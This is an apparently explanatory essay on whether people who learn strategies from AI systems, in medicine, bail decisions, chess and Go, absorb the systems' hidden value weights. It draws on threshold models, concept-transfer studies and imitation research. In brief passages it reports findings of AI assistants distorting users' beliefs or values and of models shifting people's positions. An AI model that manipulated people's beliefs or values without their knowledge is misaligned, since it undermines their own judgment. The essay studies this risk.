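# Whether people who learn concepts from AI also take on its values

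## How a skill can contain a value judgment

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can teach people strategies as well as give them answers. In medicine, law and public policy, a strategy depends partly on judgments about what matters, such as how bad it is to miss an illness compared with prescribing an unnecessary drug, or how much liberty a community should give up for safety. Reasonable people disagree about these judgments. A person who learns a strategy from an AI in one of these fields may therefore adopt the system's priorities along with the skill, even though nobody presented them as priorities.

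The question has become practical because AI systems can now teach experts. Chess grandmasters, for example, have learned patterns that researchers extracted from the program AlphaZero. Chess lessons are easy to evaluate because everyone wants to win, and players can tell from later games whether a lesson helped. Hospitals have no such score, so whether a doctor's results have improved depends on how many unnecessary treatments one considers as bad as a single missed illness. Two doctors who give different numbers can reach opposite conclusions from the same year of results.

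A *concept* is a reusable pattern that helps a person recognise a situation and decide what to do in it. The concept "needs treatment", for example, sounds like a description of the patient, but it also settles what the doctor should do, which depends on more than the patient's condition. An AI system's *objective* is what its developers built or trained it to achieve, whether or not anyone has stated it. *Value weights* are how much each consideration, such as safety, liberty or cost, counts in a decision. An objective can include weights that nobody wrote down. If developers train a system to reproduce one hospital's past decisions, it will reproduce that hospital's balance between caution and cost as well as its doctors' knowledge.

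### Estimates of the facts and value weights

Decision analysis, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, separates estimates of the facts, usually probabilities, from utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad each outcome would be. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 14-year-old boy who is short for his age, has no known disorder that would explain it, and might receive growth hormone. His doctor may think little or no extra height doesn't justify two years of daily injections, with their rare side effects. The boy may think a possible two centimetres is well worth the trouble, and his insurer may take a different view from both. All three could accept the same probabilities and still disagree. A language model such as GPT-4 has a default recommendation for this boy, as the paper points out, and that default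 reflects both the model's training data and the human feedback its developers used to refine it.

Training can change a person's decisions in two ways. An *information effect* comes from changed estimates of the facts. A *weight effect* is a change that remains when those estimates stay fixed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead this person to believe that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there, which would be a harmful information effect. Alternatively, the person might keep an accurate picture of the forest but come to believe, under pressure they do not notice, that economic needs should override environmental protection. This would be a weight effect. In both cases the person ends up supporting the development, so the decision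 alone does not show which effect occurred.

### When to treat: a worked example

Medicine has an exact formula for the point at which weights enter a decision. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits it to a 1975 paper by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. Their later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), also covers whether to order a test first. The simpler case, in which no further test is available and the doctor must either treat or not, is enough here.

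Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let B be the net benefit of treating a sick patient, meaning the utility of the outcome with treatment minus the utility without it. Let H be the net harm of treating a healthy one, worked out in the same way. Treatment is the better choice on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. Solving for p, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds

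p* = H / (H + B).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H. If the benefit to a sick patient counts 19 times as much as the harm to a healthy one, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If it counts four times as much, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. Conversely, a doctor who consistently uses a 5% threshold behaves as if B/H were 19, whether or not the doctor has ever thought of that number.

Two AI systems could estimate p equally accurately, yet one could recommend treatment when p is above 5% and the other only when it is above 20%. The table gives the net value, in units of H, of treating 100 patients at three levels of risk.

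| Probability of disease | Value if B = 19H (5% threshold) | Value if B = 4H (20% threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −60: do not treat | −90: do not treat |
| 10% | +100: treat | −50: do not treat |
| 30% | +500: treat | +50: treat |

Suppose each system trains a group of junior doctors by showing them many cases labelled "needs treatment" or "does not need treatment". Both groups learn equally well which signs go with the disease. But doctors trained with the 5% system will think a patient with a 10% chance of disease needs treatment, and doctors trained with the 20% system will not. Both groups would feel that they had learned to read patients better, and neither would have any reason to think it had adopted a view about harms and benefits. An exam made up of clear cases would not reveal the difference either, because the two systems give different verdicts only for patients whose chance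 of disease is between 5% and 20%.

A learner would also have trouble working out the weights from the verdicts, because different combinations of risk estimate and threshold can lead to the same verdict. A system that recommends treatment may have estimated the risk at 10% and applied a 5% threshold, or estimated it at 25% and applied a 20% threshold. Specialists in diagnostic imaging therefore separate a reader's *discrimination* (how well they tell sick from healthy) from their *criterion* (how readily they call a case positive). In *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, two of six examiners discriminated less well and also called tumours malignant more readily, so their rate of false alarms was not enough to determine how much each tendency contributed.

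B and H mix values with facts about how well the treatment works and how often it does damage. Djulbegovic and colleagues separate the two in a related calculation for patients who have already had one blood clot and might stay on an anticoagulant. In the trial they use, the drug cut recurrences by 81.2%, and they put the added risk of bleeding at 4.8%. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, treatment is worthwhile once the risk of another clot exceeds 0.048/0.812, or 5.9%. Patients on average regard a bleed as about three-quarters as bad, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3%. For a patient with a 3% risk of recurrence, the same trial results can therefore justify either taking the drug or stopping it, depending only on how the patient weighs a bleed against a clot.

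If an AI taught a doctor that the anticoagulant prevents more clots than the doctor had believed, the doctor's threshold for prescribing it would fall without any change in values. A lower threshold is therefore evidence of a weight effect only if the doctor's beliefs about both the treatment and the patient have stayed the same.

Human experts already differ in their thresholds. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, gave 200 clinicians written cases in which the probability of disease varied at random, and asked whether they would rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in. American physicians began testing for influenza at a probability of 4.5%, and Swiss physicians at 32%. For acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, the Americans wanted more certainty before treating (76% against 58%),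 so neither group was consistently readier to act. The researchers suggest that differences between the two health systems may be responsible. Local priorities may also affect how doctors read images. According to *Deep learning for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis via chest radiography* (2021), radiologists in India generally raised fewer false alarms and missed more cases than radiologists in the United States. Tuberculosis is endemic in India, and too many positive calls would overwhelm the testing service there. It is rare in the United States, where the aim is to prevent outbreaks. An AI that learned from either group's calls would probably learn that group's cutoff too, and could then teach it in places where a different cutoff is needed.

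The two AI systems in the example are realistic. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models on 1,248 case descriptions. The researchers asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. They compared the two answers to calculate how many unnecessary referrals each model treated as equal to one missed emergency. All the models were good at ranking patients by risk, but their default ratios varied widely and shifted with the amount of reasoning the researchers allowed. Unlike the systems in the example, most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities, meaning that the numbers were wrong even though the order was roughly right. The ratios therefore describe each model's decisions relative to its own estimates.

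Some models may not have a stable trade-off between errors to pass on. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, told four older models how much worse a missed case of diabetes was than a false alarm, and varied both the ratio and the wording. The answers changed as the stated ratio required in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and wording. A person who learned from such a model could pick up a balance between errors that nobody chose and that different wording would have changed.

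### Acting on new weights, keeping them and endorsing them

Suppose a doctor who has always treated at 20% works for a year with the 5% system. She might treat patients at 10% only while the system is running, and return to her old threshold when it is off. *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself, even when the advice is wrong, would be enough to cause this without any learning.

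She might instead keep treating at 10% after the hospital withdraws the system. This would be a *carry-over*, an effect that persists when a person later works without the AI. Her stated views could be unchanged. If a colleague asked, she might still say that the benefit of treating one sick patient is worth about four times the harm of treating a healthy one, without realising that she no longer practises that way.

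Or she might come to endorse the new weights. She would then answer nineteen to the same question and argue for that number at the next meeting about the hospital's protocol.

*Value drift* is a lasting weight effect that the person did not choose and may not have noticed. The doctor who keeps using the lower threshold but still professes the old ratio is an example. A doctor who endorses the new weights is harder to classify. She has chosen them if she heard the case for them and found it convincing, but arguably not if she acquired the habit first and found reasons for it later. Whether the change is objectionable depends a good deal on which of these happened.

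Each possibility needs its own test. Testing for a carry-over means looking at decisions people make without the AI, but those decisions cannot show what people would defend on reflection. Asking for opinions can also mislead, because an *attitude*, which is an opinion on a particular issue, can change while the values behind it do not. The doctor might start to favour a screening programme simply because she has learned that the test is more reliable than she thought.

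### Who has raised the worry

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, call this problem "implicit value transmission". They argue that language models encode preferences about what counts as a good outcome or a reasonable action, and that these preferences come from training and companies' design decisions, not from users. People who take a model's output for neutral information may then bring those preferences into their own decisions without knowing it. Across a whole population, a few developers would be nudging human values in directions they had determined. In support, the paper cites measurements of political and cultural leanings in widely used models, and trials in which models shifted people's stated positions at least as well as human persuaders did. This evidence makes the argument plausible, but it doesn't test whether people absorb a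 model's values from output they take to be neutral. The measurements cover the models and not their users, and the trials measured stated positions, which are attitudes rather than values.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno are concerned with *delegation*, in which a person adopts an AI's recommendation or framing in a consequential decision with little checking or deliberation. They are cautious about how common it is, and acknowledge that most existing studies measure willingness or self-reported use instead. Teaching could transmit values without any delegation in this sense. The junior doctors in the example might check every diagnosis against the patient's later history and find the system's estimates excellent. This would make them more confident in the lessons without revealing the ratio of 19 to 1.

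The forum post *AI models inherently alter "human values"* claims more broadly that any restatement of human values reshapes them, so even a well-aligned AI will change the values it serves. Its main example is a *recommender system*, software that chooses and orders what a user sees, usually by predicting clicks, viewing time or similar behaviour. A user with a casual interest in archery receives good archery videos and within months is training for a tournament. The recommendations matched the original interest and still changed it. The problem with so broad a claim is that it applies equally to friends, books and schools, as the post concedes for friends and family. The definition of value drift is therefore narrower and excludes changes that a person chose.

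Direct evidence from ordinary use is scarce. Sharma and colleagues ran automated classifiers over 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of an action at odds with the user's own values in 0.018%. They detected no case in which a user's value judgments had actually become distorted. The classifiers assessed each conversation separately and relied on markers such as expressions of regret, and the researchers think their figures are probably lower bounds. This method would probably miss a doctor who had absorbed a new treatment threshold as part of a skill, because the doctor would have nothing to regret and no reason to mention the change.

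## How concepts are extracted from an AI and taught to experts

The most detailed attempt to teach experts ideas taken from inside an AI used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games to learn from. Its training rewarded only the result of each game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program's internal workings for ideas missing from human play, turned them into puzzles and gave the puzzles to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Since the grandmasters also want to win, the study shows how a concept can pass from a machine to a person when there is little disagreement about the goal.

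### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and a *value*, an estimate of how well the game will end for the player. The search uses these numbers to explore lines of play and selects the one with the best prospects.

Each layer of the network turns the position into a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Layer 19, one of two layers that Schut and colleagues searched, has 16,384 of them. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, accurately predicted many human chess concepts from the activations. The match with human concepts may weaken in deeper layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, recovered human concepts from a different chess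 network with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper ones.

Schut and colleagues also concentrated on late layers. They compared positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games by counting how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games, a rough sign that AlphaZero's games contain something the grandmasters' games lack.

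The method treats a concept as a vector v, with one weight for each activation in a layer. Multiplying the activations z by these weights and adding up the results gives a score, v·z, for how strongly the concept is present in a position. To find v without human labels, the researchers compared the line that AlphaZero chose with a line that its search had rated lower. The concept had to score at least as high at every step of the chosen line (z⁺) as at the same step of the rejected line (z⁻):

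minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t.

‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. Keeping it small pushes most weights to zero, which removes irrelevant information. If a layer had only three activations, and only the first was consistently higher in the chosen line, the solution would put all its weight on the first. A vector of zeros satisfies the inequalities as written, so a working version must exclude it, for instance by requiring a minimum gap between the scores. The problem is *convex*, so any solution that is the best among its neighbours is also the best overall.

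Many vectors fit a single pair of lines, so the researchers added rejected lines that branched off at later moves. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs in which the search rated both lines about equally, because AlphaZero's choice between them could have been arbitrary.

### Choosing concepts that are new and learnable

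To find advanced ideas, the researchers started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, chose different moves. Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position. The researchers then tested whether another AI could learn each concept.

The researchers tested each candidate concept by trying to teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this version to imitate the finished program on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This *teachability* filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

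The *novelty* filter selected concepts that were easier to rebuild from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. The researchers approximated each concept's vector with a growing number of basic patterns from each source separately, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

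For each surviving concept, the researchers looked for positions in which the inequalities held for the same vector. These *prototypes* became the puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, provoking a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This detour makes a later queen sacrifice work, whereas White would be lost without the pawn move.

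### Teaching four grandmasters

In the first phase, each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. They then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or explained a concept, so the grandmasters had to find the pattern in the examples.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
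|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. This is encouraging but limited evidence. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about 5% of the time.

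The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, although the researchers had made that comparison for the AI pupil. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the result a proof of concept. They think the second would affect grandmasters less than weaker players. The study did not test whether the grandmasters still used the ideas months later.

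### What happened to professional Go

Go has a much longer record. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other very strong programs followed. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. It used the program KataGo to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the move KataGo would have chosen.

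The quality of play had changed little in 66 years, then improved sharply after 2016–17. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before the programs arrived, the first move outside those sequences typically lowered the player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than other moves did, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the difference was only about 0.1 points.

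Players could have achieved some of this by memorising the programs' moves, but the improvement remained when Shin and colleagues excluded the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. It also appeared between moves 21 and 50, when almost every game has left known sequences, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line. Professionals seem to have learned something from the programs that is general enough to use unaided in unfamiliar positions, though the study is observational and other changes in the same years may explain the improvement. According to Shin and colleagues, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) corroborated the rise in quality.

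Knowledge from a machine can also reach people who have never used it. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment on whether people would learn a counterintuitive strategy from a machine player and pass it on. If a strategy that spread this way contained a value judgment, the judgment would be harder to trace to the machine, because later learners would have learned it from other people.

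### From puzzles to explanations

Language models could add conversation to this kind of teaching. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a version of AlphaZero that talks with a player, works out what the player is nearly ready to understand, and builds puzzles around a new concept with a made-up name such as "super_chess_37". Unlike the grandmasters, the player could ask questions. The system is only a proposal, though some of its components exist.

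In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught language models new words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers. They trained only the numerical representation of each new word and left the rest of the model unchanged. The model could then describe the word's meaning in ordinary language. To check a description, the researchers replaced the word with it in a prompt and measured whether it had the same effect on the model's answers. Some descriptions passed even though they seemed unrelated to the concept to humans, so a description that passes this test can still teach a person the wrong thing.

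The 2025 proposal also mentions a word meaning "machine good", for what the model treats as a good answer. Someone who learned to apply it would be learning the model's standard of quality, but the word would at least show whose standard it was, unlike the label "needs treatment".

Other researchers have tested language models as a way to pass on human expertise. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment in which novice tutors received different written versions of experts' unstated know-how, including versions that a language model had put into words. Each novice then replied to five pupils' mistakes, and the researchers judged the replies on usefulness and caring. Those criteria are sensible, but they also reflect a view of good teaching. A tutor who thinks pupils should struggle for longer before getting help might do badly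 on both.

### Where the objective enters

Suppose a team applies the AlphaZero method to bail, the decision about whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. The team builds a simulator of court cases and trains a network on it. A search procedure then compares options, such as release with a reminder before each hearing, release under supervision, or detention with a review after a month.

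The rules of chess determine who has won, but bail has no equivalent, so the team has to put numbers on how bad a missed hearing is, how bad a new offence is, and how bad it is to jail someone who would have come to court anyway. People disagree about these numbers. The system learns to estimate value from them, and the search uses the estimates to separate chosen lines from rejected ones. For a particular defendant, the chosen line may be detention if the team counts a month in jail as a minor harm, and release if it counts the month as a serious one. This change reverses the inequality, so the optimisation looks for a different concept even though the facts of the case are the same.

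Some concepts would hold under any reasonable choice of numbers. If reminders reduce missed hearings and put almost no burden on defendants, a judge who learns when to send one has learned something about the facts. The difficulty arises with concepts drawn from cases where one option is safer and another leaves more people free.

The filters would not separate these two kinds of concept. A pattern absent from past rulings would count as novel whether judges had overlooked it or had considered it and thought it a bad reason to jail someone. The teachability test would reward an AI pupil for copying the system's decisions, whatever priorities lay behind them.

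The final exam would have the same problem. Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, which is reasonable when AlphaZero is the stronger player and everyone wants to win. If a bail exam were marked this way, judges would gain marks for adopting the system's priorities and lose them for caring more about liberty, even if they understood the pattern perfectly. A study that used the system's own estimates to measure the quality of decisions, as the one on Go did, would also count a shift toward the system's values as improvement.

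Chess players change how they weigh things when they learn from AlphaZero. According to Schut and colleagues, the program puts less emphasis on material, the total worth of the pieces on the board, and grandmasters may learn to do the same. The worth of a queen is a rule of thumb for winning, so a player can abandon it when it gets in the way. Reluctance to jail people who have not been convicted is different, because many people would call it one of the purposes of a bail system. A fall in missed hearings could not by itself show that judges were right to give it up.

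Even in chess, the AI and the human don't have quite the same goals. AlphaZero's training rewards the best move against strong play, while a human may prefer a move that causes trouble for an opponent who is tired or short of time. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), includes a drawn position in which a grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's choice because their goals differed. He could do this because he knew what the program was trained to do. A judge might not know what a bail system was trained to do, particularly if the lessons consisted only of cases and rulings.

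### Why behaviour does not reveal the objective

The judge might hope to work out the system's objective by studying its rulings, a problem computer scientists call *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward, a numerical score for outcomes. The inverse problem is to infer the reward from the behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) showed that a large set of rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. At the extreme, a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour optimal, because every outcome scores the same. Doubling every reward also leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

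The ambiguity is harmless in those two cases, but it can also hide real differences in priorities. Imagine two bail systems with equally accurate predictions. System A counts a missed hearing as four times as bad as a detention and gives no weight to violence, so it detains anyone whose chance of missing a hearing exceeds 25%. System B gives no weight to missed hearings and counts a violent offence as 25 times as bad as a detention, so it detains anyone whose chance of committing one exceeds 4%.

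| Defendant | Chance of missing a hearing | Chance of a violent offence | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 8% | detain | detain |
| 2 | 30% | 5% | detain | detain |
| 3 | 15% | 2% | release | release |
| 4 | 10% | 1% | release | release |
| 5 | 40% | 1% | detain | release |
| 6 | 10% | 6% | release | detain |

If every defendant in a court resembled the first four, the two systems would agree on every case. A judge who read all of either system's rulings there could not tell whether it was meant to prevent violence or to keep the court calendar running. She would see the difference only if she moved to a town with defendants like the last two. By then she might have spent years learning to recognise "high-risk" defendants in a way that favoured one objective over the other.

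More varied examples can help identify the reward behind an agent's behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) confirm that even perfect information about optimal behaviour is not enough to identify the reward. They show that, for a class of problems in which the agent also gains from keeping its choices somewhat random, observing the agent act on the same reward in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. Observing it with two different discount factors, which set how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones, can also be enough.

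Lessons built like the chess puzzles would probably offer little of this variety, because the researchers select examples that share one concept. This makes the pattern easier to learn, but it may leave out the cases where two objectives would lead to different decisions. People tend to infer goals from actions, so the judge would probably form some idea of what the system was for. But if she saw only defendants like the first four, she could not tell whether that idea was right.

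## Why learners may take on a teacher's goals

A judge could adopt a bail system's priorities without ever identifying them. She might copy the way it handles cases, including steps that make sense only to someone who shares those priorities. She might form a rough idea of its purpose and assume that a good judge should have the same one. Or, after a year of following its recommendations, she might infer from her decisions that she cares a great deal about missed hearings. Psychologists have studied all three processes, mostly with human teachers.

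### Copying steps that achieve nothing

Children often copy actions even when they can see that the actions are useless. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, showed 12 young chimpanzees and 16 children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator removed a bolt from the top of the box and pushed the stick into the hole underneath, where it hit a barrier. The demonstrator then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out the reward. The chimpanzees and children could see that the top hole was useless only when the box was clear, because an opaque box hid the barrier.

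Chimpanzees that started with the opaque box made a median of 59% of their stick insertions into the useless hole. This fell to 6% when they moved on to the clear box. For children who saw the boxes in the same order, the figures were 71% and 80%, although the experimenter had told them to do whatever they thought necessary and then left the room. Psychologists call the children's behaviour *over-imitation*.

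Adults also copy useless steps. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, put a similar clear box among the games at Edinburgh Zoo, where a researcher posing as a visitor opened it in front of real visitors. Of the 100 people who saw this, 84 copied some or all of the useless steps. Only 18 of the 121 people who had not seen it did the same things. Adults copied about as much as children, although nobody had asked them to and they did not know they were in an experiment.

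The implications for values depend on why people copy. They may come to believe that the useless steps work. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, argue that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as necessary, and revise their beliefs about the object to match. They trained children aged three to five to spot silly steps, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. The children still copied useless steps on unfamiliar objects. Many continued after the experimenter said the study was over and asked them to check quickly whether a toy was inside. Another group copied just as often after being warned to ignore anything silly. But when the useless step took place on a separate object that did not touch the toy's container, the children copied it no more often than would be expected from chance play. Even infants expect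 objects to affect each other by contact, so the children could not easily believe that this step did anything.

On this account, over-imitation is an information effect that rests on a mistake. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe another view, in which learners think that everyone ought to do the steps and that leaving them out is an error. This would be closer to a weight effect, because people could keep doing the steps after learning that they achieve nothing. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, tested 94 children aged five to eight with familiar objects, so there was little room for confusion about how the objects worked. Children who copied a needless action tended to rate it as more irrational, so they presumably did not think it was necessary.

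An experiment with a robot also suggests that false beliefs are not the whole explanation. In *Preschoolers' Motivation to Over-Imitate Humans and Robots*, Schleihauf, Hoehl and colleagues (2020) showed five- and six-year-olds three videos in which either a woman or a small humanoid robot took a marble out of a clear box. The demonstrator added two useless steps in the first and third videos but went straight for the marble in the second. After each video, the child had a turn alone.

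| Demonstrator | Useless steps copied after video 1 | After video 2 (direct method) | After video 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1.45 of 2 | 0.52 of 2 | 1.48 of 2 |
| Robot | 1.53 of 2 | 0.65 of 2 | 1.62 of 2 |

Children who saw no video did an average of 0.39 of these steps. By the third video, the other children had seen the direct method work, and most had used it themselves, yet they went back to the longer one. They also copied the robot about as much as the woman. But Sommer, Davidson and colleagues (2020), in *Preschool children overimitate robots, but do so less than they overimitate humans*, report that preschoolers copied robots less than people, and the review *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development* describes the same pattern in toddlers' ordinary imitation. The robot in the marble experiment had a face, spoke to the children and seemed to look at them.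 An AI teacher that presents only cases and verdicts has none of these features, so people might copy it less.

An AI's medical strategy could easily include a step that some doctors would consider unnecessary, such as a follow-up scan that rarely finds anything but is ordered because the AI's developers counted a missed cancer as extremely bad. A doctor who learns the strategy might keep ordering the scan because she overestimates how often it helps, or because she has come to think that careful doctors order it. The experiments make both explanations plausible. However, unlike the scan, the bolt on the box had no benefit, so the experiments did not test whether people adopt a teacher's view of how much a benefit is worth.

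Learners may be more selective when they know of alternatives. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children copied kind and unkind demonstrators equally until they learned that the task had more than one solution, and then they preferred the kind demonstrator's method. Similarly, a doctor who knows only the AI's strategy may have little reason to ask whose priorities it reflects.

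### Working out what the teacher wants

People also infer goals from what they see others do. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) asked people to watch a figure move around a simple maze and judge which of several places it was heading for. They compared the answers with a model that assumes the figure usually takes an efficient route, and applies Bayes' rule:

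P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

The model assigns a goal a higher probability if the observed route is a sensible way to reach it and if the goal was likely to begin with. Its predictions closely matched people's judgments.

The figure in the maze was only a moving shape, so people can see goals in things that aren't human. Schleihauf and colleagues also describe an experiment by Itakura and colleagues (2008) in which toddlers watched a robot try and fail to do something with an object. The toddlers then completed the action themselves, which suggests they understood what the robot was trying to do.

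In medicine, a learner has to infer the teacher's beliefs about the patient and its priorities at the same time. As a result, a difference in values can lead the learner to a mistaken belief about the facts. Suppose an AI recommends treatment for a patient with a 10% chance of disease because it recommends treating anyone whose risk is above 5%. A junior doctor sees the recommendation but doesn't know the AI's risk estimate or its threshold. From her own examination, she thinks there is a 70% chance that the patient's risk is 10% and a 30% chance that it is 25%. She is 90% sure that the AI uses the same 20% threshold as she does, and gives a 5% threshold a 10% chance. She trusts the AI to estimate the risk correctly. The table shows how the recommendation should change her beliefs.

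| Patient's risk | AI's threshold | Her belief before | Would the AI treat? | Her belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 63% | no | 0% |
| 10% | 5% | 7% | yes | 19% |
| 25% | 20% | 27% | yes | 73% |
| 25% | 5% | 3% | yes | 8% |

Her confidence that the patient is at the higher risk rises from 30% to 81%, while her confidence that the AI uses the lower threshold rises only from 10% to 27%. She has reasoned correctly from what she knew, but she has mostly mistaken the AI's caution for medical knowledge. She may now treat similar patients because she overestimates their risk, although her view of harms and benefits has not changed. She would discover the error only by following enough of these patients to notice that one in ten was ill, not one in four. A colleague who already suspected that the AI was unusually cautious would have been more likely to draw the right conclusion.

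Learners can correctly infer a teacher's priorities without adopting them, just as a defence lawyer can understand what a prosecutor wants and still oppose it. They are more likely to adopt those priorities if they treat the teacher as an authority on what matters as well as on the facts. Children seem to do this when they take a demonstrator's habits for rules, and a doctor might come to do it with an AI that has a long record of accurate predictions.

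### Explaining one's own behaviour

People sometimes infer their own values in a similar way. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization Is Rational*, describes a person who acts for a different reason, or without a considered one, then works out which beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible and may go on to adopt them. Cushman argues that this is often useful. Habits, instincts and social norms guide behaviour without much thought, and they may reflect experience the person has never put into words. Finding reasons for the behaviour makes that experience available for planning and argument.

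The argument is strongest when the habit came from a source that served the person's interests. A doctor who treats at 10% may have learned to do so from years of seeing what happens to untreated patients, and the reasons she finds for the habit could then be worth having. If she got the habit from an AI, her reasons would justify whatever balance the developers chose.

In the classic experiment on this kind of change, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had students do an extremely dull task and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. The students who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20. The usual explanation is that $20 was reason enough to lie, while the students paid $1 had to justify what they had said by changing their opinion of the task.

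By analogy, a doctor whose hospital requires her to follow an AI can attribute her decisions to that rule. A doctor who is free to ignore the AI but usually agrees with it can't, so she might be more likely to conclude that the decisions express her own values. But the evidence for this difference is weak. When Vaidis and colleagues (2024) ran a related experiment in 39 laboratories, people who wrote an essay against their own opinion shifted towards the essay's position, but a stronger sense of choice made no significant difference.

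This process does not depend on the teacher seeming human, because the learner is interpreting her own behaviour. It may therefore be the most likely of the three to occur when a machine shows only cases and verdicts. The closest tests are experiments on opinionated AI writing assistants, but these measure attitudes to particular issues and do not follow people as they learn a skill.

### A course in economics for federal judges

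The closest human precedent is the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, a roughly two-week residential course that almost half of US federal judges attended between 1976 and 1999. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) examined how the judges' opinions, votes and sentences changed afterwards. The judges were experienced professionals who learned general concepts from a teacher with its own outlook, then used those concepts in decisions about other people.

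Henry Manne, a leading figure in the movement to apply economics to law, organised the course. Businesses and conservative foundations paid for it. The lecturers included Milton Friedman, who favoured free markets, and Paul Samuelson, who was more liberal. They taught supply and demand, property rights, contracts, regulation and basic statistics, but did not tell judges how to decide particular kinds of case.

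A simple comparison between judges who attended and judges who did not would be misleading, because the two groups already differed. Ash and colleagues instead compared judges who all attended at some point, but in different years. Suppose two judges on the same court each vote against federal agencies in 40% of cases. One takes the course and her rate rises to 60%, while the other has not yet gone and his rises to 45%. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, or 15 percentage points. In the full analysis, the researchers fitted this equation:

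Y = judge + court and year + γ × (1 if the judge has already attended) + error.

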